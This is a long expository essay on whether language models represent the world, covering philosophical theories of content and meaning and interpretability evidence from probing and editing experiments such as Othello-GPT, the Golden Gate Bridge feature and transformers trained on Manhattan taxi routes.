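Jerry Fodor added a causal condition: a representation must also affect what the system does. If a model has just read "I ate these", its next word is more likely to be "apples" than "apple". If researchers change the activations that seem to encode "these" as plural so that they encode singular instead, "apple" should become more likely. Such experiments have found that models use internal states that encode grammatical number, although the experiments need careful controls. Fodor also required representations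 to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. As evidence for this, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study in which GPT-4 judged whether objects counted as mops or pencils. Like people, it gave more weight to an object's physical structure and how someone used it than to why someone had made it. The study looked only at answers, so it is only indirect evidence about internal states.

Structural theories require the relations among internal states to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3, which had learned only from text. They gave it small grids of 0s with a single 1 and asked for the direction of the 1. After examples of northerly and easterly positions, it could also name southerly and westerly ones. After examples that matched shades of red to numerical colour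 codes, it could predict the codes for shades of blue.

GPT-3 could also do the direction task when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual names no longer applied. This illustrates a limit of structural theories, because the same internal structure fits both the ordinary compass and a rotated one. Something else has to determine which compass the structure represents, and in the experiment the examples in the prompt did.

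Finally, function-based theories require a state to have been selected for what it indicates. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection for this purpose, since both provide a standard of success and failure. Dretske's account makes their view easier to accept, because it derives functions from an individual's learning, without needing evolution.

But the problem with the bird arises here too. A state that is active when a model processes the word "Paris" might have the function of indicating the city, the word, or what people tend to write about the city. In accurate text, a state that tracks one of these will also track the others. But when many writers make the same mistake about the city, what they write differs from the facts. Training by prediction favours repeating the mistake, so on a theory like Buckner's, the state seems to represent what people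 write. Where good prediction depends on getting the facts right, as with the train's arrival time, training might instead select a state because it tracks those facts. So different states in the same network could well have different kinds of content.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they accept that many of these conditions are a matter of degree. Even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them to some extent.

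### Can a system trained on text represent the world?

In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a word would only lead to more words, with no way to find out what any of them referred to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same problem for language models, which process lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols.

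Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding, including links to perception and action, and argue that only referential grounding matters here. A state is referentially grounded if its connection to the thing it is about gives it a meaning of its own, not just one that people read into it. They argue that the right causal history can provide this connection, and that some language models, especially those trained on human ratings, have such a history.

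On function-based theories, ratings might help because a rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will mark down the answer "Sydney", however many writers have made that mistake. The training then depends partly on facts about Australia. But a rater who doesn't know the capital will reward the mistake.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a system can have referential grounding without a body or images, and that having them does not guarantee it. A network could learn which captions go with which pictures and still have learned only associations. They do not claim that grounded models understand. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding may not be sufficient for understanding but may still be necessary, since a system whose states were about nothing could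 not have beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that text connects a model to the world through a long causal chain, in which, for example, cats cause people to write about cats and this writing causes the model's activations. This is their reply to the objection that the connection is too indirect. They add that a barometer can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

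Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the objection with a hyperintelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders' messages so well that it can stand in for one of them. Then an islander writes about a newly invented catapult. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have no idea what the message was about. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure, and suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

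### Does a model's text mean anything?

Whether a model's internal states have content is a different question from whether the text it produces has meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who pronounces French sentences without knowing French. The speaker has beliefs, but it is debatable whether the sentences mean anything when they say them. Conversely, a photocopier can print a meaningful page without representing anything on it.

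Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have no meaning unless whoever produces them has suitable intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she is talking about a baseball bat. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend the argument to all words, because any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages.

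They then argue that language models lack such intentions, partly because a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. But this is true only of the vector that the model starts with. Attention then changes the vector according to context, so "bank" ends up in a different state after "river" than after "savings". They also argue that nothing in a transformer shows whether its numbers encode language or the brain activity of a fish. But nothing in a nerve cell shows whether its inputs come from the eyes or the ears, and brains still represent sights and sounds. These replies weaken the case that models couldn't have intentions, though they don't establish that models do have them.

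Others deny that meaning requires much intention. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She knows nothing else about Peano, but if she repeats the claim, she says something false about him. The name's history connects her to Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen think it could also connect him to a model that learned the name from text. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that history is not enough, because Lucy must also intend to use the name as others do. Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor.

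### Libraries and borrowed meaning

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald develop this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and call it bibliotechnism. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a photocopier and the machine copies it, the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Its meaning is derivative in that it comes from an author who had beliefs and intentions.

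Language models also write new sentences, but these could have derivative meaning too. A simple program could take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap in another name from its data, giving "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, because the program copied the words and preserved their structure. A program that chose words at random would not preserve any structure, and any sentence it happened to produce would be like words formed by wind blowing sand. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models resemble the name-swapping program because their output depends on whether their training text is intelligible, so a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

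Hattangadi and Schoubye object that a community might speak English*, which has the grammar of English but completely different meanings. A model trained on English* could end up with the same weights and write the same strings as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility. But English* is intelligible to its speakers, so their example changes what the text means without making it unintelligible. A photocopier would also print the same marks in either case, and Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning.

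New names are a harder problem for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and state some facts. GPT-4 wrote that "Marion Starlight" was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the name is new, nobody in the training data used it for Robespierre, so the model can't have copied its reference. In a second version of the problem, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which nobody could have referred to before because they did not exist.

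Lederman and Mahowald consider four other ways in which the new name might get its meaning from people:

- **Raters:** human feedback might connect the model's words to people's intentions, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's account. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could do the task about as well.
- **Developers:** a thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended its readings to refer to temperatures. But a team might build the same language model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if that made its text meaningless.
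- **The person who writes the prompt:** a user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random process could happen to produce the same prompt.
- **Readers:** the name might refer to Robespierre because readers can learn something by taking it that way. But suppose a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog would not be using an English word.

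Most of these objections assume that the name would still refer to Robespierre in the imagined case, which a defender of the library view could deny. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a version of the view on which most of a model's text has derivative meaning but its new names refer to nothing.

If language models have intentions, they can introduce new names that refer, because on Kripke's theory a speaker introduces a name by intending to refer to someone with it. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count new names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The evidence is modest because anyone who denies that the names refer can reject it, and because a state needs more than content to be an intention. Even if "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody, the model could have had an internal state that represented Robespierre when it wrote the name.

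## How can representational content be tested inside a network?

When a language model writes about "Marion Starlight", nobody can tell from the text alone whether the model has an internal state that represents Robespierre. Researchers therefore look inside networks for features that are active when a particular subject comes up. But such a feature may only indicate its subject, as tree rings indicate rain. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe increasingly strong evidence that a feature represents some thing X:

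1. The feature responds to X, in whatever form X appears in the input.
2. It responds specifically to X, and at most weakly to similar things.
3. It affects behaviour about X, so that changing the feature changes what the network does about X.
4. It explains success. The network does well at tasks involving X because it uses the feature to keep track of X.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models at the time. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each pattern of activations as a sum of a few directions:

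activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction d across many neurons and a strength f on the current input. Training keeps most strengths at 0, so only a few features describe any one piece of text.

One of the millions of features the researchers found was active when a text named the Golden Gate Bridge or just described it, as in "the colored bridge in SF". It also responded to text about the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it. A general "bridge" or "famous landmark" feature would have done this too, so the researchers checked what else activated it. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks did, but less strongly than the Golden Gate Bridge.

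They then fixed the feature's strength at ten times its normal maximum. Without this change, the model usually answered that it had no physical form when asked about it. With the feature fixed, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and suspension cables. It also steered conversations on other topics back to the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model has something that works like a human concept. The experiment shows that the feature affects what the model writes about the bridge, but it is weaker evidence that the feature explains why the model gets answers right, because the model's answer was false and its activations were far outside their normal range. A feature that only made bridge-related words more likely might have had the same effect. A smaller change would be more convincing if the model then gave correct answers for the changed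 content. For example, if researchers replaced the Golden Gate Bridge with the Brooklyn Bridge in the model's internal state, the model should say the bridge is in New York. This kind of test is easiest in a simple setting where researchers can calculate every correct answer, such as a board game.

### Reading and editing a game board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The enclosed discs change colour, so one move can affect squares far from the new disc.

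In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict Othello moves from move sequences alone, without showing it the board or the rules. The players in these games chose at random among the legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that the trained network predicts legal moves with over 99 per cent accuracy.

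The researchers then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, but a more powerful probe might compute part of the board itself instead of finding one the network has already computed.

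In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were over 99 per cent accurate from the end of the fourth layer. The new labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it.

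Both groups also edited the network's internal board. Suppose it is black's turn and a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black disc. Black can play on the empty square because this encloses the white disc. If the white disc were black, there would be nothing to enclose, so the move would be illegal unless another line allowed it. If the network uses its internal board to predict moves, changing this disc to black in its activations should make it much less likely to predict the move.

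Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested this kind of edit on 1,000 cases. After 20 moves, they changed the colour of one disc by making the smallest change to the activations that moved the probe's reading to the new board. They compared the network's new prediction with the correct predictions for the original board and for the edited one:

edit index = (distance from original − distance from edited) / (distance from original + distance from edited)

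The index counts only the squares where the edit changes whether a move is legal. It is −1 if the prediction matches the original board and +1 if it matches the edited board. The average was −0.93 before the edit and +0.82 after. At an index of +0.82, the prediction is about ten times closer to the edited board's legal moves than to the original's.

The effects of these edits are good evidence that the internal board explains the network's success. The researchers did not use the edited boards' legal moves to fit the probes, yet the network's predictions changed largely as the rules require. Many of the edited boards could not occur in any legal game, and the edits still worked on them, so the network cannot have been recalling its answers from memorized games.

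Singh and colleagues studied how later layers use the board by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron, which predicted the neuron's activity from the state of the board. In layer 5, the trees described 913 of 2,048 neurons well. Some of these neurons respond when a particular pattern on a diagonal makes a particular move legal. The researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured how the probability of the move changed. Across 48 squares outside the centre, it fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases where only that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8 per cent where a different pattern did. These neurons therefore contribute to applying the rules, but the probability usually did not fall that far, and Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms too.

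### What counts as a high probe score?

A probe that reads the board correctly 74 per cent of the time might seem to show that a network represents the board at least roughly. But someone who had never looked inside the network might do as well by using simple facts about the moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe score with two others. The floor is the score that a predictor can get from a simple description of the input. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and Garg calculates what share of it the probe recovers:

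share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, Garg's floor is the accuracy of a predictor that is given which player placed each disc but ignores every later change of colour. It gets 0.80 of the squares right, compared with 0.74 for the linear black/white probe. The moves fully determine the board, so the ceiling is 1, and the probe's share of the headroom is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −30 per cent. This probe therefore gives no evidence that the network keeps track of colour changes. The linear mine/theirs probe scores 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, and recovers 92 per cent of the headroom by Garg's unrounded figures. A probe can therefore score low because the researchers used the wrong labels, even though the network represents the board.

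Garg applied the same method to a well-known claim about geography. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that probes could recover the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama-2, a language model, as it processed their names. But names contain clues to location, such as the ending "-shire", which probably means the place is in England. Garg found that counts of short letter sequences in the names explained 61 per cent of the variation in coordinates for places around the world and 46 per cent for places in the United States. The published probes still closed 63 to 77 per cent of the gap between these figures and 100 per cent, so spelling alone cannot explain their accuracy.

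Within New York City, the spelling of place names explained about 33 per cent of the variation in location, and Garg's margin of error for the spelling score was 29 to 37 per cent. The published probes explained 22 per cent for a smaller version of Llama-2 and 36 per cent for a larger one. Neither result is above that range, so neither is evidence of an internal city map. The names often contain boroughs or numbers, which could account for these scores.

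Published probes identified the age, gender, education and economic status of a chatbot's users with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy, but a classifier that used only word sequences from the conversations reached 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes had almost no room to outperform the classifier. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

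When the data change, a probe's score can fall because the ceiling has fallen, rather than because the network's representation has broken down. Garg trained small transformers to estimate an effect from several studies of it. To weight the studies correctly, a network must infer how much their true effects differ, which is not given in the input. A probe for the studies' total weight explained 64 per cent of the variation on familiar data and 40 per cent on noisier data. The ceiling also fell, from 82 to 47 per cent, while the floor rose from 1 to 9 per cent. The probe recovered 78 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling on the familiar data and 82 per cent on the noisier data, so the network was still using the available information about as well as before.

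These shares depend on the chosen floor. A predictor given a better description of the input would raise the floor and could make the same probe look less impressive.

### When has a network learned a model of the world?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", propose a definition that includes a similar comparison. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn its internal state into a simplified description of the world. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might have a state from which a probe could read the robot's position on a floor plan. They add three conditions:

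- The model is learned if no similarly simple function could read the same description directly from the input.
- It is emergent if no such function could read it from the output either. A network trained to name the mood of a text would obviously have information about mood.
- It is causal if the description predicts how some aspect of the output changes when researchers change the internal state.

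Their main example of a causal model is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron's activity reflected whether a review was positive. The network wrote positive text when the researchers fixed that neuron at 1 and negative text when they fixed it at 0.

This definition concerns what happens inside a network, so a program that predicted every tic-tac-toe board state by looking up the move sequence in a table would not have a model of the game.

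They also say that more work is needed to show that the geography results reflect a learned model. Statistics about which words occur together contain a rough map, since texts tend to mention nearby places together. Garg's floor rules out an explanation based on spelling but not one based on these statistics. The probes may therefore be detecting something close to stored associations between words, as someone who thinks the model was only conditioned would expect.

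An untrained network is another useful comparison. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis without correcting for the large number of comparisons, they found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that research on neural networks has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

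Brodjian and colleagues made such comparisons for simpler versions of Othello. In some versions, players could place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and in others, discs never changed colour. The researchers trained a separate network on each version and fitted linear probes to both its activations and the raw move sequence. A probe score of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing each square's most common state, and 1 means it makes no errors. The edit index is for edits made with the linear probe.

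| Placement rule | Do discs change colour? | Probe on moves | Probe on network | Edit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Next to own colour | Yes | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Next to own colour | No | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard | No | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 |

When discs keep their colour, a linear probe can read the board from the moves just as well as from the network, so the network's representation of the board does not count as learned. For the version in the last row, probes also read the board perfectly from an untrained network. The probes worked best on the versions where editing failed. The two middle edit scores varied a lot between training runs, but the difference between the standard game and the last version is very large.

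### What can an edit show?

The last version in the table illustrates how a network can contain information it does not use. With standard placement and no colour changes, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. The network does not need a separate record of colour to predict the next move. A probe can still read the colours, but changing them in the activations has almost no effect on the predictions.

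An edit can fail even when the network uses the information. In a game where players may place discs next to their own colour and discs never change colour, legal moves depend on colour, yet edits with the probe failed. The researchers then trained a small network to do the reverse of a probe, turning a description of the board into activations. When they fitted this inverse map to a single point in the game and used its output to overwrite one layer, the edit index reached +0.86. So the network could respond to a disc's colour, but the edits with the probe had not changed the activations in the right way.

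An edit may also put the network into a state it never normally enters. Brodjian and colleagues found a possible case of this in Rayworld, an artificial world in which two discs move at constant speed. The network receives a row of brightness values from 128 rays and predicts the next row. A linear probe on the network's activations explained 87 per cent of the variation in the discs' positions and speeds, compared with 31 per cent for a probe on the raw observations. But when the researchers changed the activations so that the probe's output exactly matched a new disc position, the network's prediction hardly moved towards the correct one for that position.

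A successful edit doesn't always show whether a state represents where the discs are or what the observer will see next. The inverse map did work in Rayworld, with an edit index of +0.59. But the researchers found that by the layers where overwriting worked, the network had already produced a rough version of the next row of brightness values. The inverse map probably succeeded by supplying this partial picture.

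Brodjian and colleagues attribute the difference between Othello and Rayworld to what good prediction requires. A network needs to distinguish two histories only if they lead to different expected futures. In standard Othello, there seem to be few ways to predict legal moves without working out the board, whereas in Rayworld the network can apparently predict by shifting the recent pictures, without working out the positions. To test this, they trained a network with eight rays whose viewpoint changed at every step. It had to settle on an internal state before it received the next viewpoint, so a picture from one angle was no longer enough. The index for edits with the linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. When they let the final stage reread the whole history, the improvement disappeared.

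*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that showing that a part affects behaviour does not show what the part does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, but permanently lesioning it causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden change seems to disrupt other regions that could otherwise function without it. Language models can show the opposite effect. When researchers remove one component, later ones may partly compensate, making the removed component look less important than it was. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend predicting which internal quantities an edit should change and which it should leave alone. The Othello edits come close to this, since the rules of the game specify which moves should become legal or illegal.

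### Neurons or directions?

Researchers have to decide what counts as a part of a network before they can ask what that part represents. Anthropic (2023) set out what became the standard view, that single neurons are poor units of analysis because many of them respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In one image classifier, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. If this is right, researchers need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts.

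In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped produce some of this evidence, argued that it had been misread. Cammarata attributed the many hard-to-interpret neurons in that image classifier to flaws in its design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Some neurons appear to mix several jobs because their original job expanded during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent figure is rough and depends on what counts as one job and how much weak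 activity the researcher includes.

Two other studies partly support this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described with as few active neurons as sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than the others, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some really do have several.

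In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates a model's neurons and what those neurons contribute to its output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

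In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous critic inneratom-ai (2026) objected that Goodfire's figure for weak activations came from one model, and tested 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep the loss within the same limit, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Tracing a single prediction neuron by neuron could therefore be very laborious, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

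The choice of units affects which contents researchers can attribute to a network and when they can call it mistaken. If the neuron for cat faces and car fronts is a single representation, its content seems to be "cat face or car front", and its response to a car is not an error. If a direction across many neurons represents cat faces alone, strong activity along that direction in response to a car would be an error. Researchers face the same difficulty when deciding whether a bird's internal state means "fly" or "food", but in a network they must also decide which state to interpret.

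The content we attribute to a neuron can also depend on whether we look at its input or its output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. If we go by its output, the neuron seems to represent a name rather than either thing named, so it would be poor evidence that the model represents facts about the Gospel's author.

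In a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will probably match almost any property researchers look for, whether or not the network uses it. Looking only at individual neurons leaves far fewer candidates for such a match, but may miss contents that no single neuron carries.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without assuming that only one of these is real, and different ways of dividing a network may likewise suit different purposes. In Othello-GPT, directions across neurons encode the state of each square, while some single neurons detect the patterns that make a move legal. Researchers who studied only one kind of unit would have missed part of how the network predicts moves.

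## How does counterfactual sensitivity separate a model of a situation from stored answers?

Editing a network's internal board can show whether the network uses it, but an observer who sees only behaviour needs another test, such as changing the situation. The move to the Moon, for example, separated EQUATION from LOOK-UP's stored answers. However, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that only looked up stored answers but would respond sensibly to anything a questioner typed.

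### Block's table of conversations

Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, with one side always answering as Aunt Bertha might. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he can play chess.

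Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them might be intelligent. This is a problem for interpretationists, because attributing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to the machine would predict its answers very well. Block does not require an intelligent system to work as people do, so Martians with quite different mechanisms could be intelligent as long as they did not work like his machine.

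McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that the table need not come from human writers. Ordinary methods for making programs faster could in principle turn a program that modelled Aunt Bertha's mind into the table. McDermott argues that anyone who would grant mental states to the original program should also grant them to the table. But making a program faster can remove what made it a model. If EQUATION were replaced by a table of its answers, there would no longer be one number for gravity that someone could change to get the answers for the Moon.

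### Why no real system could be the table

Block only needs his machine to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, but nobody could build it. McDermott considers a judge whose messages have at most 500 characters and use mostly common words. He roughly estimates that there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible first messages, and that a table for 50 exchanges would need more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe has room for only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubes one Planck length wide, a length far smaller than a proton.

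Because real systems have limited storage, their behaviour is useful evidence about mechanism. A system that answers sensibly across a wide enough range of new questions can't have stored all the answers, so it must work some of them out. Someone might therefore add a limit on storage to the definition of intelligence. Block points out that this would concede his argument, since such a limit concerns how a system works inside.

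Storage limits do not rule out a mixture of memory and tricks, though. Block suggests that a smaller table might converse as well as most people if it also used tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which could reply to any sentence containing "father" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" McDermott doubts that any short list of tricks would be enough. Still, for a real network, the main alternative to a model of the situation is a large collection of shortcuts that work in familiar cases.

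### Bennett's rule

Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, proposes that we should attribute the belief that P to an animal only if its behaviour occurs across a class of sensory circumstances that have in common their bearing on P, and no simpler sensory property.

Suppose an animal gives a certain call when a black patch appears in a clear sky. It may believe that a predator is near, or the patch may simply trigger the call. Bennett recommends varying the circumstances to find out which. If the animal calls at the patch whatever else is going on, that supports the trigger explanation. But the animal might ignore a kite that makes the same patch, once it has seen people flying the kite, and it might also call when it smells a leopard, hears a growl or finds fresh tracks. The trigger explanation would then be wrong, because it predicts a call at the kite and silence in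 the other three cases.

A defender of the trigger explanation can add a new trigger for each case, but then has a growing list and no account of why its items belong together. The experimenter should also check for a hidden common stimulus, such as a faint smell that was present every time. If there is none, and the circumstances share only that each gives the animal evidence of a predator, belief is the better explanation. A stuffed leopard resembles a real one closely enough to count as such evidence, so an animal that calls at it has a false belief. The call can be identical every time, since only the circumstances that set it off need to vary.

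By this standard, Block's machine would have beliefs too. It would answer "Paris" to countless differently worded questions about the capital of France, and those questions share no simple property. Bennett's rule works for animals because they cannot store a separate trigger for every circumstance. A network trained on trillions of words can store far more triggers than an animal, so testing it requires a much wider range of cases, or cases its training did not cover.

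### Changing inputs, rules and internal states

Suppose a taxi driver knows the way from a hotel to the station. An experimenter can change the input by asking for the way from the hospital, or by blocking a turn so that the driver has to find another route. The experimenter can also change the rules. If a street becomes one-way, a driver who hears about it should stop using every route that runs the wrong way along it. Behavioural tests can measure sensitivity to both kinds of change. However, a system can respond to new rules only if it can learn about them, so a failure may mean that it never took in the change.

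Researchers can also change a neural network's internal state directly, as they did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Block's machine and a driver differ in their sensitivity to such changes, which behavioural tests alone cannot measure. The machine would answer correctly about changed inputs and rules, because its list includes conversations in which the judge announces a new one-way street. But altering one line of the list would affect only the conversations that contain it, while altering one street in the driver's mental map would affect every route that uses it.

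### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether transformers could learn a street map from directions alone. Each training example named a start and a destination in Manhattan and listed the turns between them, such as "north, north-east, east". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from "noisy" shortest routes that imitated the effects of traffic, and some from random walks.

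All the networks did well on ordinary tests. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes between new pairs of start and destination were the shortest possible. But Vafa and colleagues point out that legal moves can be easy to find. If players dropped discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns were full, a program could choose columns at random, with no information about the board, and still make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns would so rarely be full.

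They therefore devised two stricter tests. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the network allows the continuations that are possible only after one of them. A perfect score on either test is 1. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached.

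| Trained on | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network that was best at finding shortest routes was therefore almost unable to navigate after a few wrong turns. Random walks include many odd routes, so the third network had more relevant training, which may explain some of its advantage.

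Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's routes. The result included streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They then added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that occasional errors in following a correct map did not explain the network's results.

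### A second look at the taxi network

That conclusion now looks wrong for the network trained on random walks. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a largely accurate map in its activations. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections tested, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least nine times out of ten. A probe could predict which intersection the taxi would reach next for 89 per cent of the legal moves tested. When they edited the represented position, the network's next turn usually changed as the map required, so the network was using this information.

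The network's failures seem to come mostly from losing track of its location. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. When it is late in a long ride but still far from the destination, which was very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for another can take over. The network then chooses a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent in one test, and success with frequent detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. The second improvement is modest, so this probably does not explain every failure.

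The compression test was misleading too. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed it. In every pair, the activations correctly indicated the intersection where both routes ended, so the network represented the routes as leading to the same place. Its mistakes came later, on the difficult continuations. Heyes and Dickinson's warning about negative results in rats applies here. A system that fails a behavioural test may lack a model, or may have one it can't use reliably in the conditions of the test.

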